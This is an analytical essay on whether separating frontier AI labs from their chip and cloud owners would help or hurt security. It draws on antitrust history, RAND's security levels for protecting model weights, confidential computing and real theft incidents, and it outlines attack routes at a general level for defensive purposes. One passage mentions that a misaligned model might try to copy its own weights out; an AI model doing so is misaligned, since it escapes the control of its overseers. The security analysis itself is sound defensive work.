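Some commentators made a similar complaint about the original lawsuit. The Washington Examiner's *The DOJ’s antitrust division must reverse its favor to China* accused Omeed Assefi, who ran the Antitrust Division when it sued, of undermining the government's efforts to keep Huawei out of American networks.

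The security argument may have been both sincere and a cover for the lobbying. In court, the government would have had to explain how combining the second- and third-largest suppliers would take business from Huawei, which American rules already kept out of most of the U.S. market. Because the case settled, the government never had to do so. The security argument had more influence here than in the Qualcomm case and received less scrutiny.

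### Google and the sale of its AI investments

The Google search case is the closest an American court has come to separating parts of an integrated AI firm. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, mainly by paying companies such as Apple to make its search engine the default. That November the Justice Department and a group of states proposed that Google sell its Chrome browser and its stakes in companies with competing AI products, the best known of which was Anthropic. Under the proposal, Google might also have to sell the Android operating system if other remedies did not work.

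Google objected on security grounds from the start. Its chief legal officer, Kent Walker, wrote that selling Chrome would endanger Americans' security and privacy, and that the proposal as a whole would discourage investment in AI. In early 2025 the company made its case to the new administration and also argued that the United States was in a race with China for technological leadership.

On 7 March 2025 the Justice Department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI investments and asked only for advance notice of future ones. The department said AI companies had given it evidence that a ban could have unintended consequences in a fast-changing market. Anthropic had opposed a forced sale because it would have lost a large investor.

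Anthropic's opposition explains better than Google's security campaign why the department dropped its demand that Google sell its AI stakes but kept its demand that Google sell Chrome. Anthropic had something to lose from the sale of the stakes and nothing obvious to lose from the sale of Chrome. Google's security objections were most specific about Chrome, and if officials had accepted that a weaker Google endangered the country, they would have had at least as much reason to drop that demand too. The department's stated reason for the change was about the AI market. The security campaign may still have helped, and the timing has led people to credit it.

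### Could Chrome survive without Google?

The argument about Chrome was more technical. Google said the browser contained so much of its own technology that a sale would compromise users' privacy and security, according to Wccftech's *A Judge Decides It’s An “Overreach” To Require Google To Divest Chrome*. For example, Chrome's warnings about dangerous websites and stolen passwords run on systems that Google also uses for other products.

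Both sides called witnesses on this at the remedies trial in spring 2025. Parisa Tabriz, who ran Chrome, described the browser as the result of 17 years of work with other parts of Google and doubted that anyone else could recreate it. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist who testified for the government, thought a new owner could take over without breaking much. Most of Chrome's code is already public as Chromium, and other companies build browsers on it.

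They disagreed less about the facts than about how good the replacement would be. A buyer could copy the code but would have to rent Google's supporting services or build its own, so much would depend on the buyer's money and skill. Perplexity, a small AI search company, made a multibillion-dollar bid, and OpenAI had said it was interested.

On 2 September 2025, Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome or a possible later sale of Android and instead imposed rules on Google's conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025). Google may not make exclusive contracts for its search engine, Chrome, its voice assistant or its Gemini app. It must share some of its search data with competitors and sell them search results while they develop their own technology.

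Mehta gave several reasons for refusing a sale:

- **Weak link to the offence.** Google had broken the law through its contracts. In a passage quoted in NTD's *Federal Judge Orders Google to Share Data With Search Competitors*, Mehta wrote that the government "overreached" by going after assets that Google had not used to impose illegal restraints.
- **Milder remedies.** The government had not shown that less severe measures would fail, as the law firm's summary in Hughes Hubbard's *Court Issues Remedies Ruling in United States v. Google Search Case* explains.
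- **Practical risk.** Mehta called a sale "incredibly messy and highly risky", a phrase quoted in Briefly's *Google Gets to Keep Chrome, Must Share Some Search Index Data*. He accepted that Chrome had never been a separate business and depended on Google's staff and systems, and he doubted that a new owner could maintain its quality.
- **New competition.** AI chatbots had begun to draw people away from ordinary search, and Mehta thought a judge should be humble about predicting where this would lead.

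None of these reasons depends on national security. Google's warning about users' security overlapped with the practical risk, but Mehta treated that as a question of whether people would get a worse browser, not whether China would gain. National security did affect who could benefit from the remedy, because Google has to share its data only with "qualified competitors", and a company that poses a risk to national security does not qualify. The remedy stopped short of a sale because the government failed to prove its case for one.

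Sam Weinstein, a former Justice Department antitrust lawyer, told the ABA Journal that the decision fitted judges' traditional wariness of breaking up companies, especially those that have grown organically. Colorado's attorney general, who led a group of 38 states in a related lawsuit, was confident that Google would lose its appeal against the finding that it was a monopolist. In early 2026 both Google and the government gave notice of appeal.

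The advertising technology case ended similarly at trial. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for the software that websites use to sell advertising space. The Justice Department asked her to order the sale of AdX, Google's advertising exchange, but Hendrix reports that she also declined to break up the company. In both cases, Google was found to have broken the law but was not ordered to sell a business, and it did not need its national-security argument to avoid a sale.

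### How reliable the warnings have been

Only one of these cases tests whether the security warnings were correct. Microsoft, Qualcomm and Google avoided the measures they had described as dangerous, and HPE completed its purchase. Because the disputed remedies never took effect, these four cases neither confirm nor refute the warnings.

The AT&T breakup, the one case that tested the security objection, caused the kind of problem the Pentagon had predicted, but on a smaller scale. Coordination suffered when AT&T's local companies became independent, orders took longer, and someone had to create a new organisation to do what one company had done before. But the breakup did not have a lethal effect on the network. The Pentagon had assumed that nothing could replace common ownership, but it then helped to build a replacement. Supporters of a breakup can fairly point out that the worst did not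 happen, though opponents can reply that this was partly because the Pentagon had raised objections.

The source of a warning has also mattered. AT&T helped write the Pentagon's arguments in both of its cases, and Microsoft's executives described flaws in their own software as a danger to the country. Officials cannot ignore companies, which know more than anyone else about how their systems work, but they need staff who can check what the companies say. Greene found in 1981 that the Defense Communications Agency lacked such staff.

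Phillips writes that security officials have usually opposed antitrust enforcement, and he finds the newer argument that breakups help security "hardly intuitive". The telephone record gives that argument some support. After the 1984 breakup there were more networks and routes, and during AT&T's January 1990 outage most customers of its competitors could still make calls. But separate ownership offers limited protection, since local networks in several regions failed in 1991 after their owners had bought the same software.

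### How far telephones and browsers resemble AI

The AT&T case is a good guide to one kind of security, keeping services running. After a split, an agency that used Gemini on Google's cloud would have two suppliers to call when something failed, and each could blame the other. The Pentagon faced the same difficulty in 1984, and a joint emergency centre and a guaranteed point of contact would help for the same reasons. Separation may even be easier for AI firms in one respect, because independent labs already run their models on rented clouds, whereas nobody in 1981 had run the Bell System in pieces.

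The resemblance to past cases is much weaker for theft. AT&T's most valuable inventions were in patents, which anyone could read and which the 1956 settlement required it to license. A company that copied the design of a transistor still had to learn how to manufacture it, whereas someone who steals model weights gets a finished product. No court in the cases from AT&T to Google had to move anything so easy to copy and so costly to make, so those cases provide little evidence about whether separate owners would lose more weights than an integrated firm.

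The past cases have mixed implications for the contest with China. AT&T had no foreign competitor in 1984 that could take over its domestic network, while American AI firms compete with Chinese ones worldwide. Lucent's collapse shows that a country can lose an industry within a decade of leading it, but European companies took most of the business at first, and the breakup was only one of the causes.

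Chrome and Gemini both depend on Google's computers and engineers. A judge who thought Chrome could not easily survive alone might think the same about a frontier lab with much larger computing bills. But the public can already read most of Chrome's code, and browsers do not need a huge training run every few months. Separating Gemini would therefore have different costs, and a court would need new evidence to judge them.

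There is also a legal difference, which could matter more than any technical one. Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome largely because Google had not used it to break the law. If a court found that a cloud company had given its own lab the best chips and kept them from competing labs, common ownership of the cloud and the lab would be the reason for the offence, and Mehta's main objection to a sale would not apply. A law such as Jayapal's would avoid the question.

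## Whether integrated firms protect model weights and clusters better

Past breakup cases provide little evidence about theft, so the evidence has to come from AI companies and from break-ins at the firms around them. It supports part of the defenders' claim, because a company that designs its own chips and runs its own data centres can build in protections that a tenant has to ask for. But such a company also has more employees and products that an attacker could get in through, and no public evidence shows that integrated firms lose fewer secrets than others.

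### How thieves could get the weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a non-profit research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal weights. After interviewing 32 experts and looking for real examples, they found that attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against computer systems of some kind. Most of the methods follow one of four routes.

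A remote intruder breaks in over the internet by exploiting a software flaw or stealing a password, then moves between systems until they reach one that holds the weights. State hackers keep a stock of "zero-days", flaws still unknown to the software's maker, but they may not need one if a researcher has left a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

Insiders already have some access. An employee may copy files out of greed or resentment, or because a foreign agency has paid or blackmailed them. The agency can also get one of its own people hired. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

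A thief can also go through a supplier, such as a cloud company, a maker of network equipment or a contractor whose staff can log in to the lab's systems. Someone who gets into a data centre can attach a device to a machine, tap a cable or pick up the faint signals that the equipment gives off. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

Owning the whole stack mainly affects a firm's exposure to attacks that come through suppliers. Google does not depend on another company's cloud staff to keep Gemini safe, but a foreign agency can still try to bribe Google's own employees. RAND stresses that strong defences against one route of attack do not make up for weak defences against another.

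### RAND's security levels

Nevo and colleagues also defined five security levels, according to the attackers that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures RAND expected it to take |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, ordinary cloud security |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
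| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Encryption while the model runs, hardware limits on output, four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed widely about the highest. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best state hackers.

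At the lowest security levels, renting is an advantage because a small lab gets a variety of protections by using a modern cloud. RAND advised organisations at that stage not to build their own. The case for integration therefore has to depend on the higher levels, where standard products are no longer enough.

### What the labs promise

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its recommended security levels on what a model can do. For models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. It recommends SL3 once a model has substantially sped up AI development, and SL4 for a model that could do the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost, though it says the whole industry would have to adopt SL4. Google adopts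 RAND's goals but not its lists of measures. It can also accept a lower level than it recommends, for example if its protection matches what other companies give similar models.

Anthropic rents most of its computing, and its promises are similar. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits it to maintaining or improving the "ASL-3" safeguards it introduced in 2025. The policy mentions security roughly in line with SL4 only as a recommendation for the industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. Anthropic does promise to fund "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and to log all critical AI development work so that it can use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by employees or models.

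OpenAI uses categories of its own, which do not correspond neatly to RAND's.

These are promises about future models, and outsiders cannot easily tell which security level any lab has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a speaker from a task force on the highest level said that labs' actual levels were not public and that developers sometimes still kept weights on their own research machines and laptops. Neither combining a lab with its chip and cloud suppliers nor separating them would fix that practice.

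Google does not promise clearly stronger security than Anthropic, and one reason it gives for not going higher is the harm to innovation. If integration made strong security much cheaper, one might expect Google to promise more. These promises are only weak evidence about actual security, since Google says its protection may often exceed the levels it recommends.

### Work on the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier labs. The task force's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is designed for an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts with years to spend and a budget of up to $1 billion. It also treats the model as a possible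 insider, since a misaligned model might try to copy its own weights out.

They would keep the weights in "weight enclaves" inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only approved code and physically limits how fast data can leave. The limit helps because frontier models are so large. If the weights take up two terabytes and the link out carries one megabyte a second, copying them takes 23 days, even if every other defence has failed. Some of RAND's experts had considered such limits extremely useful, while others had thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

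Some of this would be easier for an integrated firm. The chips need special features, such as the ability to block the host computer from their memory, and designers have to include them years before the chips go on sale. Thiergart and colleagues advise labs to approach chip makers while a design can still be changed, because labs cannot influence it afterwards. Google can arrange this between two of its own departments. RAND also suggested that a lab at SL5 should use only hardware and software that it developed itself or got from an extremely reliable source.

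Elsewhere in the draft, Thiergart and colleagues favour having several suppliers. They want more than one source for critical components where the market allows it, and would send traffic between sites through two encryption devices from different makers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. A firm that makes everything itself would have to make a deliberate effort to get this variety.

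The biggest obstacles to protecting model weights and clusters do not depend much on ownership. No private employer can vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting will be enough. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, add that states pose threats no company can handle alone, and that the government should help pay for protection that companies cannot justify commercially. Some of these authors disclose that they work for or own AI security companies that could gain from the advice. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

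### Two chains of custody

Suppose an integrated firm trains a model on its own chips in its own data centres, stores the weights there and runs the model for customers on the same kind of machines. An independent lab, in a simplified version of Anthropic's situation, trains its model on a cluster rented from one cloud company, then copies the weights to two other clouds to serve more customers. The custodians in each case would be as follows.

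| Arrangement | Custodians if cloud companies can read the weights | Custodians if encryption keeps them out |
|---|---|---|
| Google running Gemini on its own machines | 1 | 1 |
| A separated Gemini lab renting only from Google | 2 | 1 |
| An independent lab renting from three clouds | 4 | 1 |

The numbers can change with the contracts. If Google installed Gemini in a customer's data centre, the customer might become a custodian. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property might give it access to OpenAI's weights even if Azure encrypts its memory well. The table also leaves out chip makers, who could weaken the weights' protection without holding a copy.

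Breaking up an integrated AI firm would increase the number of organisations involved, but not immediately the number of people. The day after a split, the same technicians would look after the same machines, although some would work for a different company from the researchers. Even less would change for clusters than for weights, since Google's cloud business would still guard the buildings and update the chips' firmware, the basic software built into them.

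An integrated firm can respond to security problems faster. If someone finds a flaw in the firmware of a TPU, Google can write, install and test the fix itself. A lab that rents computing from a cloud company may not learn of the flaw until that company discloses it. A single security team can also connect a late-night visit to a data centre with an odd login and a large transfer of data, whereas two companies might each see only part of this. Google's model lab also benefits from security systems the company built for its other businesses.

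Separate companies can share warnings by contract, but their lawyers may slow them down. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that fear of antitrust law discourages competing labs from working together on security, including against distillation (training a model on a stronger one's outputs). In-house lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at other labs directly. Congress removed much of the same fear about ordinary cyber threats in 2015, and a bill that members of both parties introduced in July 2026 would protect security cooperation between AI labs. People who helped develop the idea behind the bill wrote the article, so it is not a neutral source.

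A cloud company and an independent lab should have less to fear from sharing with each other than two labs do, because they are mainly supplier and customer. If Google had to give up Gemini and stay out of models, its cloud business would no longer compete with the lab. In this respect, complete separation could make sharing easier than it is now between Google and Anthropic, which are competitors as well as supplier and customer.

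Integration also creates security risks. A company that also runs a search engine, an advertising business and a phone system has many employees who do not need access to the weights but may share offices and internal tools with those who do. Each product gives attackers another possible way in, and the products may share a login system, so that someone who can forge a login to one can get into others.

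RAND's main advice at SL3 is to shrink the attack surface aggressively. By SL4, the remaining attack surface should be small enough for specialists to check all of it, often by hand. An integrated firm can follow this advice by isolating its lab from the rest of the company. But the more isolated the lab is, the less it gains from being part of the company.

### Encrypted computing on rented machines

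Labs can encrypt weights in storage and in transit. They are most exposed while the model is running, because the chip needs the actual numbers. On an ordinary rented machine, the cloud company's management software could read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. In outline, it works as follows:

1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip, and gives customers a way to check signatures that the chip makes with it.
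2. Before a job starts, the chip records exactly which firmware and software it is about to run, and signs the record. This is called attestation.
3. The lab's own server checks the signature and compares the record with the approved versions. Only if they match does it send the key that unlocks the weights.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read, and encrypts any sensitive data again before sending it out.

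If every step works, the cloud company runs a model whose weights its staff cannot read, so it is no longer the weights' custodian. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this approach was a strategic next step, although the technology was not ready for everyday use. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts and officials for their 2026 paper, and the group ranked the approach fourth among all AI security priorities and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth.

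This protection still has gaps. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a secure area in the machine's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, according to Thiergart and colleagues, so a flaw there could expose the weights. Manufacturers also do not promise protection against physical attacks, which the cloud company's technicians are best placed to carry out. Current systems also cannot stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to extract data. A research design called Ascend-CC addresses some of these weaknesses by not relying on the main processor for security. Labs could also restrict their chips to a small set of programs that they have checked for leaks.

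Confidential computing cannot protect a lab from its own employees, or from an intruder who has taken over the server that hands out the keys. It also depends on the chipmaker being honest. This is a particular problem for labs that rent TPUs from Google or Trainium chips from Amazon, because the company that vouches for the chip is also the one the encryption is supposed to keep out. A lab that rents an Nvidia chip in an Amazon data centre gets a more independent check. Separating chips from clouds would improve security in this respect, but Jayapal's framework appears to leave them together.

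For now, encryption only partly closes the gap between the two chains of custody. It already makes theft harder for a curious or corrupt cloud employee, but it offers much less protection against a state that can get its own people into the building, which is the kind of attacker that matters at SL4 and SL5.

### Would the pieces be too small to defend themselves?

In 2020 Foster and Arnold found some support for the view that smaller companies are worse at protecting their secrets. Small businesses run a greater risk of cyberattack and are less likely to identify their attackers. They may also be worse at vetting investors and business partners, and more likely to leak confidential data. Facebook's Nick Clegg said in 2019 that the company would spend more on security and safety that year than its revenue at the time of its 2012 stock-market listing.

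But Foster and Arnold point out that the pieces of a technology giant would not be small. YouTube on its own, for example, would probably keep the security resources of a large company. The useful comparison is therefore between a large company and a gigantic one, and Foster and Arnold could not say which would be safer.

They also list ways for smaller companies to catch up on security. Several companies can share warnings and the cost of an intrusion-detection service, and a company that wants government customers can make strong security a selling point. The largest firms also have a security disadvantage, because their enormous stores of data are a "one-stop shop" for foreign intelligence agencies.

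A separated Gemini lab would resemble YouTube more than a small business. It could afford a good security team, but it would have to divide whatever money it could raise between security and computing. Foster and Arnold wrote when model weights were much less valuable to thieves than they are today, so their evidence about ordinary businesses is a poor guide to how much a frontier lab would choose to spend on security.

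### Break-ins and leaks

RAND names Google and Microsoft among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. In Microsoft's best-known breach, in May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the American ambassador in Beijing. The hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

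The hackers had obtained a digital key from 2016 that Microsoft used to certify logins to consumer accounts, and they forged logins with it. The key should not have worked for business and government email, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, reported in 2024 that the intrusion was "preventable and should never have occurred". Microsoft had stopped replacing these keys by hand after an outage in 2021 and had not automated the job, so the old key still worked. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, using detailed logs it had paid extra for. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had got the key. The Board concluded that the company's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

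Microsoft owned the login system, the email service and the cloud beneath them. The shared login system let a failure on the consumer side spread to government email, although defenders of integration say that owning all three should have made the attack easier to spot and stop. But the Board also found that other big cloud companies had protections for their keys that Microsoft lacked. Google, which is at least as integrated, had rebuilt its defences after a Chinese break-in in 2009. How well a company is run may therefore matter more than how many layers it owns.

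Google's best-known loss was to an insider. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, began copying confidential files in 2022 and took well over 500. The files described Google's AI chips, the machines built around them and the software that joins thousands of chips into a cluster. Ding pasted the material into a note-taking program on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which kept Google from noticing at the time. While Ding was working on start-ups in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building so that Ding would appear to be at work. Google discovered the theft only after Ding uploaded more files in December 2023. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

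Ding was not charged with stealing weights. He took what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge behind AI systems. A later RAND report defines a parallel set of five levels for these insights and explains that they are much harder to contain than weights because they are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's heads. Integration may have made this theft worse, since one company held secrets about chips, networks and cluster software that might otherwise have belonged to several. But Ding could have stolen from an independent chip designer in the same way.

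The clearest case of unauthorised access to a frontier model in 2026 involved contractors at data-labelling companies, which help train models by rating their answers. In April an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few of these contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to access models that were not part of their work, including Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable.

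The access route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was exposed for about two weeks of that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors could use the model, but nobody took its weights or any customer data.

SiliconANGLE (2026) had reported that month on what was probably the same incident. In that account, a group on an online forum used the login details of a member who worked for a contractor. They found the model with the help of information from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training start-up.

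Common ownership of chips, cloud and models would not have prevented this, because none of the companies involved was a cloud provider. Google and Meta use outside labellers too. But the incident shows how far a lab's supplier network can extend. Anthropic disclosed in August that roughly 50,000 people had had access through its feedback platforms to models without the biological-weapons filters, and that outside vendors had vetted them.

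Weights did leak in two cases. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted it online. In January 2024 the French start-up Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of Mistral's models. Meta owned large data centres and Mistral did not, but both lost control of their weights by giving copies to people outside the company.

### Why the incidents do not give a theft rate

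Adding up these cases would be a poor way to compare integrated firms with the rest, because the cases involve different kinds of loss: emails, design documents, use of a model and the weights themselves. The companies also differ in how many secrets they hold and how often they are attacked. Google has far more employees than Anthropic, so it would probably have more thefts by insiders even if each employee were equally trustworthy.

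Most thefts may also be missing from the count. The most skilled intruders usually stay hidden for years, and national security experts told RAND that the public never hears about the vast majority of the top state operations they know of. The known cases also depend partly on who looks for them and who discloses them, so a company that reports its failures will look less safe than one that does not. Anthropic published its contractor incident in a report on its own risks, and The Next Web found nothing comparable from Anthropic's rivals.

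Even a perfect record would not prove much with so few companies. Suppose five firms each went three years without losing any weights. If each firm's true risk were 18% a year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of this happening. Dividing the five into integrated and independent firms would leave even less data on each kind. The incidents are more useful as evidence of how thefts happen. Most of those described here began with poor control of credentials, insiders or outside recipients, and all three problems exist in both kinds of firm.

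### The risk during a split

A breakup would also create a temporary danger, which could be serious even if the two companies ended up safer than the original. For some months, staff, passwords and systems would move between companies, and several weaknesses on RAND's list would become more common at the same time.

During the move, engineers would make extra copies of the weights to avoid losing any. They would also set up temporary accounts and network links, and might forget to remove some. Security software that looks for unusual behaviour would be less useful because the move would produce a lot of it. A transfer of several terabytes at night would normally set off an alarm, but now it might be scheduled. Criminals could send convincing messages asking employees to reset their passwords for the new company. Some employees would be angry or worried about their jobs, and RAND counts disgruntled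 employees among the attackers that an SL3 system has to stop.

No frontier lab has been separated from its cloud, but a Microsoft acquisition illustrates a similar risk. The Cyber Safety Review Board criticised Microsoft for letting an employee of a newly acquired company connect a laptop to its corporate network in 2021 without detecting that hackers had compromised it. Microsoft suspected a link to the 2023 email intrusion but had no specific evidence. A breakup would separate networks rather than join them, but each company would similarly have to decide which of the other's people and machines to trust, at a time when its security staff were already busy.

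A split could also delay longer-term security improvements. Secure buildings and chips take years to plan, so a company forced to separate in 2027 might find it harder to be ready for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. If Google's lab and chip team were separated while designing a better-protected TPU, they would need a contract to finish it together.

How long the danger lasts depends a lot on how the companies carry out the move. The staged handover of keys and accounts outlined earlier would limit the number of people with access at any time. The companies could reduce the risk further by timing the split to fit the release of a new model. The lab would train that model under its own accounts and keys, so the most valuable weights would never have to be transferred, and the old model would stay where it was until customers stopped using it. But the lab would have to be ready to protect a training run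 by itself before the run began, and a court or Congress would have to allow a date that depended partly on the lab's research schedule.

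## Whether separation adds points of attack or removes single points of failure

After a split, more companies may hold a lab's weights. Defenders of integration see each extra company as another place to steal from, while supporters of breakups see each extra supplier as a backup. Both can be right, because the first concern is theft and the second is outages. A thief needs to breach only one company to get the weights, but a service that can run at several suppliers stops only when all of them fail.

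### One breach against three failures

Suppose a lab keeps its weights with three cloud companies and can run its model at any of them. Each company has a 5% chance of a breach and a 5% chance of an outage in a given year, independent of the other companies.

The chance that all three companies avoid a breach is 0.95³, or about 85.7%, so the chance that at least one loses the weights is about 14.3%. The service stops only if all three fail, and the chance of that is 0.05³, or 0.0125%. With a single company, both chances would be 5%. Moving from one company to three therefore makes theft almost three times as likely and a total outage 400 times less likely.

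The second result depends heavily on the companies failing independently. Suppose half a percentage point of each company's 5% risk comes from a shared cause, such as a bad update to software that all three use. Each company's risk is still 5%, but the chance that all three fail rises about fortyfold, to about 0.51%, and the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it.

| Cloud companies | At least one breach | All fail, no shared cause | All fail, with the shared cause |
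|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 0.25% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.0125% | 0.51% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 0.0006% | 0.50% |

The second supplier brings most of the benefit. A fourth supplier adds about four percentage points to the risk of theft but hardly reduces the risk of an outage, because the shared cause keeps that risk at 0.5% or more however many suppliers there are.

The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real rates. The example also leaves out several things that could change the result:

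- **Timing.** The table gives the chance that all the companies fail at some point in the same year. Unless the outages are long, independent ones will rarely overlap, so the true risk is lower. Theft is permanent, so it makes no difference whether two breaches happen together or months apart.
- **Quality.** The second and third companies may be worse at security than the first. For three custodians to be as safe together as one with a 5% risk, each would have to get its own risk down to about 1.7%.
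- **Capacity.** The companies still running may not have enough spare chips to take over the work.
- **The size of the prize.** One company that holds everything is a more attractive target. If the extra attacks raised its yearly risk from 5% to 14.3%, it would be no better at keeping the secret than the three companies.

Cryptography can also keep a single breach from exposing a model's weights. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes encrypting the weights and giving a part to each founding country, so that no country could run the model alone. But if every part were needed, any one holder could stop the project. Dividing the key among three holders, any two of whom can unlock the weights, reduces both risks. If each holder has an independent 5% risk of theft, the chance that at least two shares are stolen is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single custodian.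 The same calculation applies to loss of service. However, this protects only stored copies, because a machine that runs the model needs the complete weights.

### What each kind of breakup changes

If Google gave up Gemini and the new lab rented computing only from Google, the model would still depend on one cloud. The lab might gain a second custodian, but it would have no backup unless it spread its work to other clouds, as Anthropic already does. It would be freer to do so than a lab inside Google, but it would have to adapt software written for TPUs to other chips and pay for capacity it might seldom use.

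Ramzanali notes that some customers already use several clouds to protect against failures, but that these arrangements are far from comprehensive. Moving large datasets also takes a long time and incurs fees. Ramzanali's sample bill therefore combines separation with rules that would make it easier to move data and connect services. Those rules may do more for redundancy than separation would, since they would also help customers of clouds that stayed integrated.

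A horizontal breakup adds a supplier, but at first not a very independent one. The day after a split, the two halves of Google's cloud would run the same software on the same kinds of chips. If four of the five percentage points of risk came from shared causes, a customer who used both halves would have a 4% chance of losing both, hardly better than the original 5%. The protection would improve over the years as the companies' systems became more different, unless both kept buying from the same suppliers, as the local telephone companies had before the failures of 1991.

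Splitting a cloud provider could still help customers who use only one of the two new companies. If each company served half of a country's hospitals, an outage at one would leave the other half able to take patients. Each hospital would be as likely to lose service as before, but the hospitals would be less likely to all lose it at the same time.

### The monoculture argument

In *CyberInsecurity*, seven security specialists compared the world's computers to a field planted with a single crop (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003). Windows had well over 90% of the market for personal computers. They argued that a program able to infect one Windows machine could therefore infect almost all of them, because they shared the same flaws. The Nimda and Slammer worms had recently spread in this way. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but protecting against such a cascade requires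 a different kind of system, because spares with the same flaw can be infected too.

The monoculture argument is that systems sharing the same flaws can fail together. Some of its advocates thought unique and valuable targets were easier to protect, because a society can identify them and concentrate its defences there. Model weights are that kind of target. The argument therefore supports separation more as a way to keep services running than as a way to prevent theft.

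Geer and colleagues also gave little support to a vertical split. They considered the abandoned plan to split Windows from Microsoft's other software "of little value" because it would create two monopolies whose customers were just as dependent as before. They wanted Microsoft to publish the details of how its programs connect and to offer Office on competing systems. They also suggested that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

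The cloud market as a whole would already pass that test, although one company could still dominate a particular agency or industry. In early 2024 Amazon had 31% of the market, Microsoft 24% and Google 11%, according to figures in Corrigan. Nvidia's 90% share of graphics processors would easily fail the test. A flaw in Nvidia's firmware could affect several clouds at once, whoever owned them.

Geer and colleagues saw a security risk in integration itself, because programmers pay more attention to security in components that must deal with outside software than in those that "expect to speak only to friends". A boundary between two companies adds connections that someone could attack, but it also gives engineers on each side a reason to distrust what the other side sends. More such distrust might have prevented a stolen consumer key from being used to access government email at Microsoft in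 2023.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had campaigned against Microsoft during the antitrust case and later defended large technology firms, published the paper. Geer and colleagues said they reached their conclusions independently. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of a security consultancy after the paper came out, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

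### Why variety can make security worse

Bruce Schneier, another of the seven, later had doubts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he pointed out that computers with the same operating system still differ in their firewalls, updates and settings. The Storm worm, for example, infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also argued that variety is expensive, and that experts can often protect one system better than less expert staff can protect two. Each additional system also gives attackers another way in, so a varied network may be only about as secure as its weakest part.

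Critics had made similar points soon after the original paper. RedMonk's *Monoculture or Mass Hysteria* (2003) noted that a company with two systems has to watch for flaws in both. Bradner (2004) accepted that if an organisation ran ten unrelated operating systems, a flaw would affect only about a tenth of its machines, but doubted that anyone could find more than three.

Schneier's conclusion that two systems are little better than one is reasonable for an office full of computers, where a worm that infects half of them still does enormous damage. But it is wrong for a service that can run in full at either of two suppliers, because adding the second brings most of the benefit of having several. For example, a hospital that can switch its whole records system to another cloud can keep the system running if one cloud fails.

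Market share also affects how often attackers target a product. Freedom to Tinker (2004) used the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra risk of using a popular product, which attracts more attacks and spreads infections faster. A horizontal breakup might reduce this penalty by making each company a smaller target. A vertical split probably would not, since a frontier model is worth as much to a thief whether or not its developer owns a cloud.

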